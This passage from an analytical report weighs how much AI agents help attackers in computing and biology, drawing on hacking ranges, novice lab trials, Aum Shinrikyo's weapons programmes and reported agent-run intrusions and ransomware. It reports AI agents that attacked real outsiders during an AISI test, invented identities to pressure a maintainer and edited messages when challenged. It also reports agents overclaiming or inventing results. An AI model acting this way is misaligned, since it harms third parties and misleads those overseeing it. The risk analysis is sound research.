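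| Zero Energy | Internal systems within reach by mistake, no planted route | Automated protection, no staff | Median of 15.4 hours | 12 of 12 runs finished (GPT-6.2 Astra) |

GPT-5.5 is older than either Astra model, and even GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run on Zero Energy, at 5 hours and 18 minutes, would have exceeded the Fudan test's time limit. That limit may therefore account for part of the low score. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that larger budgets might have raised the success rates.

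*RangeFactory* (2026) describes an automatic method that built 1,148 test networks. Leading agents were much better at breaking into early machines than at using each foothold to reach the next part of the network, which suggests the same difficulty with long chains.

Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* tested 18 models by having them attack a realistic company network. It scored them from the network's own logs, so agents got no credit for work they only claimed to have done. The report concluded that a leading model could carry out an entire attack on its own. According to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*, nearly every model found a flaw that the testers had planted, but none of the nine models that searched a large software library for a genuine unknown flaw found one.

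That last result does not generalise far. In the Fudan experiment, GPT-5.5 discovered an unknown flaw in a widely used program without being asked to look for it, and the Astra models found routes that nobody had planted. Together, the results suggest that success depends heavily on how hard the target is, so a test on one network gives only a rough idea of an agent's chances on another.

### When someone might notice

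None of AISI's published range results includes a security team that watches for intruders and responds. This may be the most important omission, because even a successful step can give an attacker away. An agent that always succeeds on an unwatched network could do much worse on a watched one, and nobody can use the Zero Energy results to calculate how much worse.

In a few of the Fudan networks, a simulated defender reacted to suspicious activity, and others ran software that blocked known attack programs. Agents sometimes adapted and recovered when this software stopped them. But they also repeatedly set off decoys and triggered warnings in the logs. Liu and colleagues consider stealth an open problem for agents. The experiment used models that came before the Astra models, and no comparable public result shows whether newer models are harder to detect.

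In July 2026, AISI ran 122 attempts at a range challenge with seven models, which it had deliberately given internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* says that in 10 of these runs, agents took action against real people or organisations outside the test, which AISI had not intended. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious, an agent tried to get harmful code accepted into a public software project and invented identities to put pressure on the person in charge, who refused the code.

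When the task proved difficult, the agents kept looking for other ways to complete it, and one edited its earlier messages after someone challenged it in public. In some runs, faulty instructions had made the task seem impossible by permitted means, but agents also behaved this way when the instructions were correct. Such persistence may help an attacker if the agent finds a route he had not thought of, but it may also expose him if the agent attacks people he never meant to involve.

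The most serious attempts failed. AISI gives much of the credit to human caution, but warns that several came close to succeeding. The behaviour began on 25 July, and the institute's security monitoring raised the alarm on 28 July. Staff then stopped every run within an hour. Defenders can end an operation quickly once they notice it, but an agent may have days to work before then. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident and resumed most of its testing around the start of October, with tighter limits on internet access.

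### Advice compared with an agent

These experiments measure what agents can do alone rather than uplift, and Zorz notes that AISI did not measure how much the Astra models could help a human attacker. However, the results give a good indication of how much agents could help a novice.

Suppose a novice has a 1% chance of taking over a network like Zero Energy with a search engine, and a 5% chance with a chatbot's advice. His information uplift is 4 percentage points. If he can instead give the goal to an agent that succeeds at least 78% of the time, his execution uplift is at least 77 points. The 1% and 5% are invented, but even if advice raised his chance to 40%, the agent would nearly double it. With only advice, he still has to do work that requires an expert's skill, which the agent would do for him.

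For an expert, execution uplift consists mainly of more attempts and more targets. He might well succeed on one network without AI, so an agent cannot raise his odds there by much. But it can save him days of work, and at a median cost of $168 he could attack many networks at once.

Information still matters when an agent carries out the attack. Liu and colleagues repeated their tests with hints about the location and type of the weaknesses. With the most specific hints, GPT-5.5's success rate rose from 16.1% to 33.0% on the web applications and from 31.7% to 46.3% on the networks. On the web applications, most agents gained the most from being told where to look. These agents could often carry out an attack they had failed to find, which is the opposite of the weakness that the sceptical claim describes. A knowledgeable person working with an agent could therefore achieve more than the agent's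 unaided score suggests.

In computing, execution uplift now looks much larger than information uplift for an unskilled attacker, at least against small, unmonitored networks. A catastrophe would require more, perhaps staying hidden for weeks, taking over several large networks together, or using control of computers to cause physical damage. Cooling Tower is the only one of these ranges that involves industrial equipment, and the best published result on it is success in 3 of 10 runs.

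Restricted access to the most capable models is another obstacle to misuse. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026 with tighter safeguards on risky security work and extra vetting for users who want fewer restrictions. But users can remove such safeguards from a downloadable model. AISI estimated in the summer of 2026 that the best downloadable models were 4 to 7 months behind the leading closed ones in cyber ability. If the same lag applied to GPT-6.2 Astra, a downloadable model would match it between March and June 2027. AISI cautions, however, that past lags do not show whether downloadable models will repeat the most recent jumps in ability.

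## Laboratory trials and past weapons programmes

Laboratory work gives slower feedback than an attack on a computer network, and each retry costs more. Cells take days to grow, so someone may not notice a mistake until after using up the materials. Agents still can't do most of this work themselves, so researchers have mainly tested how much AI advice helps people to do it.

### Novices in a real laboratory

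By early 2025, models could beat specialists at answering questions about laboratory problems. According to a METR post by a researcher who helped run the largest trial so far, it was still unclear whether novices could use AI to do laboratory work they couldn't otherwise do.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe that trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of comparable laboratory experience. They randomly gave 77 access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the developers' safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless stand-ins. They had a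 goal for each task but no instructions. The assessors did not know which group each sample came from.

The main measure was whether people completed the three central tasks. Four people with models (5.2%) and five without them (6.6%) did. The models seemed to help most with growing cells, where 69% of the people who had them succeeded, compared with 55% of the others. That difference fell just short of statistical significance. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80% of those with models succeeded, compared with 63% of those without, and this difference was significant.

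Only nine people completed the central tasks, so the trial could not rule out a large effect in either direction. The 95% confidence interval for the models' effect runs from cutting the completion rate by three quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

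Hong and colleagues later pooled the results of all five tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with models also got further. When the researchers divided the tasks into 22 steps, the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because people must complete the early steps of a task to reach the later ones, so an early lead carries through.

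In some ways the participants had it easier than a secret group would. They had a fully equipped laboratory, free materials and as many attempts as time allowed, and they did not have to combine the separate tasks into one project. A secret group would have to pay for its failed attempts and hide them. Even with these advantages, 94% of the participants did not finish. But they had only eight weeks, and a determined group could work for years.

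### Bad advice or clumsy hands?

One explanation for the low completion rates is that participants lacked tacit knowledge, the skill that people gain through practice and find hard to put into words. Some of the trial's results fit this explanation. Both groups rated YouTube, where they could watch someone do the work, as more helpful than any single model. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells, and the model group's confidence in the models fell over the eight weeks.

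In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) found another cause. They and a colleague, working for the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND, read the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. They concentrated on a step that required only a computer, in which participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a supplied set and a suitable way to join them.

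In the model group, 41% of the people who could have succeeded at the bench made the correct product (12 of 29). The original analysis had suggested a rate of 21% (12 of 56), so the difficulty seemed to lie in the hands-on work. It had recorded that 56 of the 60 people who requested materials asked for the right ones, but many had requested several pieces of DNA, only some of which were right. The notebooks showed that 27 people used a wrong combination in their last attempt and another four had the right pieces but the wrong method, so only 29 could have succeeded.

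Of the 48 people who requested materials and failed, 31 had started with a wrong plan and failed before their manual skill could make a difference. More than half of those with a correct plan also failed. If all 60 people had started with a correct plan and succeeded at the same 41% rate, about 25 would have finished the task. That estimate is probably too high, since the people who chose correctly may also have been better at lab work.

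The claim about misuse depends on the assumption that models already give good advice. In this trial the advice was unreliable, and the novices could not tell when it was wrong. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 give better answers to badly worded questions and no longer make several of these mistakes. A repeat of the trial might therefore find more information uplift, even if nothing about the lab work had changed.

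### Trials without a laboratory

Models help novices much more when the whole task is done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to models raised novices' accuracy on a set of biology tests from about 5% to more than 17%. The largest gain was on a programming exercise, where the average score rose from 0.17 to 0.78. But on long written answers about virology, novices with models scored slightly lower than those without (0.53 against 0.58).

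*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot study in which Los Alamos National Laboratory employees who had never done this kind of laboratory work tried to make common laboratory bacteria produce a harmless substance. Some used an AI model, and others had only the internet. The study had about ten participants, too few to show clearly whether the AI model helped.

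Developers run their own trials, but most test written plans. According to Anthropic's 2026 system card (safety report) for Claude Mythos Preview, plans by biologists with doctorates scored 64% when the biologists had a model and 37% when they had only the internet. None of the plans was fully workable. The gain suggests that AI also helps people who know enough to recognise bad advice. But a plan that scores well may still fail in a laboratory, and published laboratory trials appear to have tested only novices.

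OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2, which the data scientist Stephen Turner (2026) quotes in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes a test in which two experts in pandemic science asked an unfiltered version of GPT-6.2 Astra for ideas for new biological threats. They used simple, open-ended requests, as an attacker without special knowledge might. They judged the model weak at combining known concepts into new threats, but an attacker copying a known method would not need that ability.

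SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that the model's biology results were mixed compared with those of earlier models, with no clear jump in ability. The same model took over AISI's hardened network in every run, so an agent's success at attacking computers is a poor guide to its progress in biology.

### What agents have done in biology

Agents that work on biology problems seem better at reading evidence than at deciding what to do next. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave five leading agents the records that real laboratories had at 20 decision points in drug discovery and genomics. The agents had to choose the next step, and the researchers scored each answer on about 20 criteria drawn from what the laboratory had decided. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each met about 41% of the criteria, and the other three agents met between 18% and 30%.

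The agents met 47% of the criteria for identifying something, but only 21% of those for choosing, committing or ranking. No agent met any of the 13 criteria about which experiment should come first, and each wrong choice in a laboratory can waste weeks.

No agent met 45% of the criteria, so retrying with a different model would not have helped much, but a little human help did. For each of five central decisions that every agent had got wrong, the researchers added one sentence directing GPT-6 Astra to evidence it already had, and it then got all five right. One of these sentences only told it to prioritise the experiment that could distinguish a cause from a bystander. A trained scientist could easily give such a hint, but a novice might not know that one was needed.

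Reilly and colleagues ran each agent once per task. Their company sells this kind of training data, so it has an interest in showing that agents need more of it. The decision a laboratory actually made is also not always the only good one.

Automated laboratories go further by letting agents act on physical materials. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes AutoDNA, which scientists at Shanghai Jiao Tong University built to turn ordinary requests into experiments. Its agents planned the work and ran the instruments, and in one demonstration they stored a digital message in DNA and read it back. People had built and configured the laboratory, and they still prepared and replenished its supplies, dealt with a few equipment failures and interpreted some of the results. The demonstrations did not involve living cells.

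Automation can make parts of biology as tolerant of failure as computing. Scientific American reports on an AI-driven system that tested more than 36,000 mixtures in two months, or about 600 a day, and cut the cost of making a protein by about 40% compared with a published benchmark. At that rate, a single failure hardly matters. This approach works for small, quick tests that a robot can run side by side, but not for steps that take weeks or need a large amount of material.

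The robots also need looking after, as the title of Sisson's *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (2026) suggests. In other experiments, people do all the physical work. For example, OpenAI and the start-up Red Queen Bio had GPT-5 improve a routine laboratory procedure over several rounds of experiments, and the model introduced a mechanism that was new to the procedure. GPT-5's role was closer to advising experts than to running a laboratory.

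The test closest to a long biological project is a simulation that the company Sequitur Research ran for the GPT-6.2 system card. It represented several weeks of work on harmless organisms, and GPT-6.2 Astra had to design the experiment, operate instruments, recover from mistakes and interpret the data, with no human guidance after the start. Such a test could directly measure how well a model recovers from mistakes, but this one assumed an advanced, well-funded facility, and OpenAI has not yet set a threshold for a worrying result.

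### Advice and execution on one scale

No study seems to have measured information uplift and execution uplift in biology on the same scale. The computer-only trial comes closest, because it scored novices without a model, novices with a model and models alone on the same questions. Models alone often scored higher than novices with a model, so many of those novices would have done better to submit the model's answer unchanged. But answering a question is only a small part of a project, and nobody has made the same comparison for laboratory work.

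Researchers would need to compare similar groups of people working towards the same harmless physical result. One group would have the internet, another would also have a chatbot, and a third would have an agent that could plan the work, analyse the data and run automated equipment.

Low completion rates make it very expensive to test whether agents help people more than chatbots do. Suppose that 8% of people finish with a chatbot and 12% with an agent. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, a trial would need about 880 people in each group, more than 11 times as many as Hong and colleagues had. Scoring partial progress would reduce that number, but it would be less clear what the result meant for finished projects.

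The comparison also depends on the laboratory's equipment. An agent that could add a great deal when connected to a room of robots might add very little when connected only to a laptop. Few people who want to cause harm have access to laboratory robots.

### How Aum Shinrikyo kept trying

Past weapons programmes provide a different kind of evidence, because the groups behind them had to complete the whole project in secret. Aum Shinrikyo was a Japanese religious cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, killing more than a dozen people. Danzig, Sageman and Leighton (2011) reconstructed the cult's weapons programmes in *Aum Shinrikyo*. According to a review by NTI, a security organisation, they drew on long interviews with key members, some of them on death row.

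Aum's biological programme began in 1990 and failed for five years. The cult tried several times to spread biological agents in and around Tokyo, but investigators know of nobody who fell ill. The chemical programme started later and within about a year and a half had killed eight people, in a 1994 attack in the city of Matsumoto. It also had many failures. Attempts to kill a rival religious leader went wrong, and one of them badly injured a cult member. A factory built to make nerve gas in bulk never worked as planned.

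Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, explained the difference between the programmes when he presented the findings. According to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), he said that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", whereas a properly trained chemist can follow a recipe. The cult's chief chemist had suitable training, but its chief biologist had trained in virology, which did not prepare him well for his work for the cult.

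Aum could keep trying after failures for several reasons. It had a great deal of money, its own land and buildings, and loyal followers with science degrees. Japanese police were reluctant to investigate a registered religion. The biological attacks also made nobody ill, so the police had nothing to investigate. When neighbours complained in 1993 about a foul smell from one of the cult's Tokyo buildings, officials did not discover the cause.

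A failure was unlikely to end Aum's campaign, so the group should have succeeded eventually if each attempt had any real chance. Its biological attempts may have had almost none, because the same underlying faults affected one attempt after another. The group also learned little from five years of failures because it had no good way to check its work. When a release harmed nobody, members could not easily tell whether they had grown the wrong thing, damaged it later or spread it badly.

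Such attacks can fail repeatedly even when each has a substantial chance of success. If a group makes ten independent attempts and all of them fail, its chance of success per attempt could still have been as high as 26%, since at that rate ten failures in a row would happen about 5% of the time. Danzig and colleagues compare the danger from groups like Aum to Russian roulette, in which most of the chambers are empty. They also point out that the cult had significant failures before its successes, so a record of failure is not a reason to dismiss a group.

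Aum could tolerate failure only until it drew police attention. Early in 1995, after a newspaper linked traces of nerve gas to the area around its main compound, the cult destroyed much of its stock. It prepared the subway attack in a hurry because it expected a police raid. The pressure left the group with less material and time, but it did not deter the attack and probably brought it forward.

### Skill that instructions leave out

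Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, thinks Aum's difficulties are typical. In *Barriers to bioweapons* (2012), she drew on the history of the Soviet and American programmes to argue that a group can gather the necessary information and expertise and still fail. She applies the argument to AI in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*.

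Her main example is a Soviet weapon designed in Russia for production at a factory in Kazakhstan. The factory had detailed instructions, samples and trained staff, but took five years to produce the weapon. The staff could not fill the gaps in their knowledge until the original designers came to work beside them. Adapting the procedure to local equipment and conditions took three more years of experiments, and the final product differed from the original.

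Ben Ouagrham-Gormley concludes that written instructions, including AI advice, are always incomplete. Novices can't judge whether the advice is right, and many participants in the trial by Hong and colleagues had this problem. Some of the missing knowledge is held collectively by a team, in shared habits that its members could not fully describe and that disappear when the team breaks up. Secret groups have particular trouble building such knowledge because the measures that keep them hidden also stop members from learning from one another. Each stage of a programme also needs different skills, and a good result at one stage can be ruined at the next.

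SecureBio scientists reject a large part of this. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and four colleagues (2026) argue that "tacit knowledge" covers skills that differ greatly in difficulty. They estimate that a novice can learn basic manual techniques in days with a supervisor or weeks without one, can learn to run a whole procedure in order in weeks to months, and can learn to adapt one to new conditions in months to years. By their estimate, only learning to diagnose unfamiliar failures always takes years. They contend that the simplest routes to harm need just the basic skills, which thousands of secondary-school students learn.

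The 2025 trial partly supports both sides. More than half of the novices without AI learned to grow cells within eight weeks, although Hong and colleagues had expected this task to be difficult because it requires sterile technique and judgement of cell health. That result fits the view of Jia and colleagues. But very few of the same novices completed all three central tasks, which fits Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's point that mastering one stage is little evidence of being able to complete the whole process. The Soviet factory is a less direct comparison because it had to produce a weapon on an industrial scale. A small group that wanted less material could avoid some of the factory's problems, and it might need much less of a pathogen that spreads from person to person.

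### What a more reliable agent would change

The trials and the historical cases suggest several reasons why such projects fail. Greater reliability would help with only some of them.

| Cause of failure | Effect of a more reliable agent |
|---|---|
| A wrong plan or a wrong choice of materials | Could remove much of it, though better advice might do the same |
| Skipped steps and poor records | Could remove most of it, if people report accurately what they did |
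| Misread results | Could reduce it, but agents are still weak at choosing the next experiment |
| Poor manual technique | Little, unless robots do the work |
| Knowledge that only an experienced team has | Some, as a shared memory, but not skills that nobody has described |
| Leaders who ignore bad news | None, if they ignore the agent too |
| Interruption by police or lack of supplies | Little directly, though the group might need fewer members |

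Better advice could prevent some of these failures even if agents did not improve. A competent adviser might have told Aum's biologists that their results did not support their confidence. A chatbot could give a similar group the same warning today, so the unreliability of agents would not be a dependable safeguard.

In bench work, the effect of an agent's reliability depends mostly on how reliably the person following it works. Suppose a project has 30 steps, an agent plans each one correctly 98% of the time, and a novice carries each one out correctly 90% of the time. If errors can't be corrected, the project succeeds in 2.3% of attempts. A perfect agent would raise that only to 4.2%. If the novice improved to 98% and the agent stayed the same, about 30% of attempts would succeed. The agent's errors become the main obstacle only once the person or robot doing the work is more reliable than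 the agent.

An agent could help a novice more if it noticed his errors, for example by examining photographs of his work. Trial participants with access to models could already upload images, but 40% never did, and those who uploaded more did no better at growing cells. The trial used models from 2025, and participants had only four hours of training in using them, so the result may not last.

The effect on organisation is harder to predict. Aum's strict hierarchy made it easy to start and fund the weapons programmes, but Danzig and colleagues found that it also distorted how the cult developed and assessed them. An agent has no career to protect and might report failures that a frightened follower would hide. But the experiments on overclaiming found that agents also claim to have finished work they have not, and a leader who wants good news may believe them. A reliable agent could also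 let a smaller group cover more kinds of expertise, leaving fewer people who might inform the police. No historical case can test that, since every past programme had to recruit its experts.

More capable novices could also cause more accidents. Aum continued its programmes despite repeated accidents. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* warns that AI may increase the total risk of laboratory accidents by leading more people to attempt advanced work without safety training. An agent that helps an unskilled person get past a project's early failures may bring them to a stage where their mistakes endanger others.

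## Reports of real attacks run largely by agents

Several recent cyberattacks used AI agents, which no past weapons programme did. The agents worked on real networks whose owners might notice them, and the attackers suffered the consequences of the agents' mistakes. Reports on these attacks give some evidence of which errors agents correct in practice and which tasks attackers still leave to people.

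### An espionage campaign against about 30 targets

In September 2025, the AI company Anthropic discovered that a hacking group was using its agent Claude Code to spy on technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. If a handful means five, the group got into about one in six of its targets.

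The 80–90% figure that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites comes from this case and is Anthropic's estimate of the agents' share of the tactical work. The group's own software divided each attack into tasks for several copies of the agent. People chose the targets and decided when to move from studying a network to attacking it, whether to use stolen passwords, and which data to take. In its shorter public summary of the case, Anthropic put the number of critical human decisions at perhaps four to six per campaign.

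According to the full report, the agent typically worked for one to four hours while looking for a way into a network, and a person worked for two to ten minutes. While taking data from a database, the agent worked for two to six hours and a person for five to twenty minutes. Even if each hour of the agent's work needed ten minutes of supervision, one person could run about six attacks at once.

A small share of the work can still decide the outcome, as in the earlier example where a person took over two of a project's 20 steps. Anthropic's report does not show how the campaign would have gone if the agents had approved their own next moves.

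The agents often overstated their findings and sometimes invented them. They claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. The operators therefore had to check every result, which Anthropic calls an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Some of these checks are much easier than others. Software could check passwords, because a false one fails as soon as someone tries it. The operator needs to know something about the subject to recognise that a supposed secret is already public.

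The agents seem to have had less trouble staying coherent over long tasks. They could resume work over several days without anyone having to reconstruct what they had done, partly because the group's scaffold tracked each attack while the agents wrote detailed notes. An agent that would lose track of a long attack by itself may therefore be able to continue it in a scaffold built by a skilled attacker.

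The campaign ended when Anthropic noticed the sustained activity and banned the accounts. A failed break-in can alert the target, and an attacker who rents a model also risks being noticed by the company that runs it. Attackers can avoid that second risk by running a downloaded model on their own machines.

### Doubts about Anthropic's account

Several security researchers were sceptical of the report when it came out. They complained that Anthropic had published no technical traces, such as network addresses, that other defenders could look for in their own records. They also pointed out that the attackers had used common hacking tools and that few of the attacks had worked. Some suspected that the report was marketing, because calling a model dangerously capable also advertises it.

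Anthropic based its estimate of the agents' share of the work on the pace and pattern of the activity. At its peak, the campaign made thousands of requests and carried out several operations per second, far faster than a person could type. This speed is good evidence that software was issuing the commands, but weaker evidence that a model was choosing them, because ordinary hacking scripts are also fast. Anthropic had records of how the group used Claude, but outsiders cannot check its interpretation of them.

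The objection about common tools does not count against the main claim. Anthropic says the attackers relied overwhelmingly on publicly available tools, and it considers the agent's operation of them to be the new development. The low success rate is a better objection to calling the campaign a triumph for AI, but an espionage group can gain a lot from a few successes. Anthropic also admits in the report's summary that its product overstated and invented findings, which would be unlikely in an advertisement.

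In 2026, security companies that do not sell Claude described attacks with a similar division of labour. Their reports strengthen the evidence for the general pattern, which no longer depends on Anthropic's account, although the 80–90% figure still does.

### JADEPUFFER and the lost key

Ransomware encrypts a victim's data so that the attacker can demand payment for the key. In July 2026, *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) described what Clark's employer, the security company Sysdig, believes is the first documented ransomware operation run by an agent. JADEPUFFER is Sysdig's name for the attacker. The agent entered one server through a known flaw and used that server to attack another, which held a company's database. It sent more than 600 distinct sets of commands.

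At one point the agent created an administrator account for itself but could not log in. It tested two possible causes, deleted the faulty account and, 31 seconds after the failed login, sent commands to build a working one. The new login worked 11 seconds later. When the database later rejected a deletion, the agent removed what was blocking it and tried again. Clark emphasises that the agent had to diagnose each failure accurately to make these repairs. By contrast, earlier agents attempting the security puzzles described at the start had typically failed to debug their work after an error.

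The agent then encrypted 1,342 configuration records with a random key and deleted the originals. It displayed the key once but failed to save it or send it anywhere, and did not correct this mistake, so the victim could not recover the records even by paying.

The ransom note may also have given the wrong payment address. The address belongs to a working wallet, but it also appears as an example throughout Bitcoin's developer documentation. Clark could not tell whether the model had copied it from its training data or the operator had supplied it. If the model copied it, any ransom would have gone to a stranger. The agent also wrote that it had backed up the data before deleting it, but Clark found no evidence of a backup. SC Media's *1st ‘agentic ransomware’ JADEPUFFER invades database at machine speed* therefore passes on a warning to investigators not to take an agent's comments at face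 value.

The difference between the repaired login and the lost key fits the earlier point about success checks. The agent could tell at once that the login had failed, but losing the key produced no error message. The encryption had worked and the note was in place, so the fault would have come to light only when a victim paid and asked for the key. An agent that repairs nearly every error it detects can still ruin the project through one it misses.

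The mistake undermined the attacker's aim and made the harm worse. Extortion works only if victims believe that paying will bring their data back, and this attacker could not return it. The victim lost the data permanently, when a payment might otherwise have recovered it. The error would not have hindered an attacker who only wanted to destroy the records. Unreliability may therefore protect less against people who want to cause damage than against people who want money, at least where the damage is easy to cause.

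The intelligence company ZeroFox concluded from the case that agents' attack programs were unreliable and likely to produce broken extortion demands. But Clark (2026), in *JADEPUFFER evolves*, reported on 20 July that the same operator had returned with a purpose-built program that lets the attacker recover the key. The operator could have learned about the lost key from Sysdig's first report, which was public. Nobody outside the operation knows whether a person or an agent fixed the problem.

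In the second attack, the agent again recovered from a failure. Its first attempt to deliver the new program failed, so it wrote a series of scripts for a different approach, each correcting a fault in the one before. It had a working version in less than six minutes. But the attacker had returned to the same server, where Sysdig was still recording everything. Clark mentions planted text and a "jail" for captured files, which suggests that this server was a decoy.

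### How much did a person direct JADEPUFFER?

Clark's first report described the operation as "driven end-to-end" by a language model. He later said, according to HSToday's *The ‘First’ AI-Run Ransomware Attack Still Needed a Human to Begin*, that a person had set up the operation, provided its servers and chosen the victim. Someone had also obtained the database password in an earlier break-in and given it to the agent. ITPro's *It’s a marker of where extortion tradecraft is heading* gives a similar account and adds that the model managed the rest of the attack.

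Aaron Walton, an analyst at the security company Expel, thinks much of the coverage overlooked the human operator. In *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (Scholes, 2026), he describes the operator as apparently unskilled, because the operator let a model encrypt a system without making sure that it stored the keys. On this view, the key was lost because the operator failed to supervise the agent. The loss may also have been the agent's error, since it wrote the faulty commands and nobody corrected them.

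The two sides largely agree on the facts. JADEPUFFER does not show that an agent can carry out an extortion campaign unaided. Silicon Canals argues that the bottleneck has moved to choosing victims, preparing servers and obtaining passwords, which people still did. JADEPUFFER gives more support to the claim that an agent can do the skilled technical work for someone who lacks the skill. But Walton infers the operator's lack of skill from the mistakes in the attack, and a skilled person who paid little attention could have let the same mistakes through.

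The Decoder's *JADEPUFFER is the first agentic ransomware operation* noted that neither the victim, the police nor any other security company had confirmed the case, and that Sysdig sells products that detect such attacks. Brandefense (2026), updated in October 2026, still described it as a single vendor's report. Sysdig does not know which model the attacker used or what instructions it had.

### Moving on when a target resists

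An attacker does not need an agent that can repair its errors if he can find an easier target. *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale*, published by Amazon's cloud division, AWS, in February 2026, describes one such attacker, a Russian-speaking individual or small group with limited technical skill. Between 11 January and 18 February, the attacker broke into more than 600 firewalls, about 15 a day, in more than 55 countries. Firewalls are devices meant to keep intruders out of a network. The attacker got in by finding ones with weak passwords and no second login check.

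The attacker used at least two commercial AI services to plan the work and write software, then took over the central account systems of several organisations. But almost anything beyond the simplest, automated methods failed. The attacker recorded repeated failures in their own notes, and described one victim's most important systems as "well-protected". When a target resisted, the attacker usually moved on to another.

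This attacker could tolerate failure because any of a huge number of targets would do and a failed attempt had almost no consequences. Someone who needs to disable a particular power company's network cannot switch to another target. This attacker also abandoned the well-defended targets, and an attack on essential services may well have to overcome such defences.

In the attack AWS describes, the AI acted mostly as an adviser and programmer. Its commands were technically accurate, but the attacker could not adapt when conditions differed from the plan or work out why an attempt had failed. In the JADEPUFFER case, the agent adapted and diagnosed failures itself. The two attacks involved different targets and probably different models, so they are not a controlled comparison. But they illustrate why an unskilled person can gain more from AI that carries out an attack than from AI that only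 gives advice, since with advice alone he has to notice and fix the errors himself.

In October 2026 the security company Symantec described an agent built for attacks on an even larger scale. According to *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (Poireault, 2026), the agent's designers intended it to take up to 100,000 actions without human approval, including finding targets, breaking into them, stealing passwords and mining cryptocurrency on victims' computers. It looked for AI services that other people had left exposed and used them for its reasoning. The owners of those services would pay for its failed attempts, and the attackers would avoid bans on their own accounts.

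If attackers can make someone else pay for computing, even a very low success rate may be worthwhile. But nobody knows this agent's success rate. Symantec captured the agent's full instructions when the attackers used a decoy that imitated an unprotected AI service but did not run their tools. The limit of 100,000 actions reflects what the designers hoped for and doesn't show how long the agent could work before a fatal error.

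### Who repairs the errors?

The security company Bitdefender found signs of a division of labour in an attack on a group of schools in Britain. In *3AM Hits European Schools*, a November 2026 report, Baciu studied the timing of the attacker's commands. Across nine retries, the next attempt came 40 to 101 seconds after a command failed, whether it changed one detail or rewrote the whole command. The attacker took minutes to move on to a new task.

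Baciu infers that a person was choosing each new task while a model handled the retries. He could not examine the attacker's machine, so he cannot rule out that someone was copying commands and results between the network and a chatbot. The attack succeeded, at least in part. Coker (2026), in *3AM Ransomware Used Human-AI Hybrid Tactics in UK School Estate*, reports that the attackers took financial data.

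If Baciu's interpretation is right, the attacker left the model to recover from most of its errors and did the planning. The sceptical claim suggests nearly the reverse, with people rescuing the agents. Leaving recovery to the model makes sense when each failure produces a clear error message. In the laboratory tests described earlier, agents were also weak at choosing the next step, which this attacker seems to have kept for himself.

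An attack on an American retailer in September 2026 allows a rough comparison of hacking with and without AI. According to Symantec's *How AI Revived a Stalled Attack on a U.S. Retailer*, the attackers first typed their commands by hand. They made typing errors, and security software stopped every program they tried to run. The next day they sent long, error-free scripts that appear to be AI-written. Within minutes they were collecting passwords and moving to other machines.

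This suggests a large benefit from AI, but a more skilled colleague might have taken over, or the day the attackers had had to think may explain the improvement. Symantec also identified the AI from the style of the commands, which doesn't show whether an agent ran them or a person pasted them from a chatbot. We therefore can't tell from this case whether AI helped by carrying out the attack or by supplying information.

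### Speed, persistence and detection

In other cases the clearest change was speed. Unit 42's *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack*, from the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a ransomware attack that took less than ten hours. The investigators estimate that human teams would normally have needed about two weeks. A person set the goals and made the important decisions, while the agents carried out the work and changed their plans as results came in. The evidence that the attacker used AI includes files and scripts typical of agents and the attacker's own statements during the ransom negotiations.

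One protective rule stopped the attacker from planting hidden access in the company's cloud configuration, but the rest of the attack continued. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes another fast attack, in which agents compromised thousands of login credentials in under six hours and dealt with technical problems without an operator.

A fast attack can succeed even if it is detected. Suppose an agent sets off an alarm in its first hour and the defenders take a day to respond. An attack that lasts two weeks will probably fail, but one that lasts ten hours will be over before anyone intervenes. The chance that a failure ends the campaign, a term in the earlier formula, therefore depends on how quickly defenders act as well as on what they notice.

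Defenders who respond quickly can still benefit from an agent's carelessness. Sophos' *When the attacker is an AI agent* describes a "loud" attack that triggered existing detections. Sophos, which sells security software, found that the same signals reveal human and AI intruders. *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026) reports that agents in several campaigns used standard tools and left distinctive traces.

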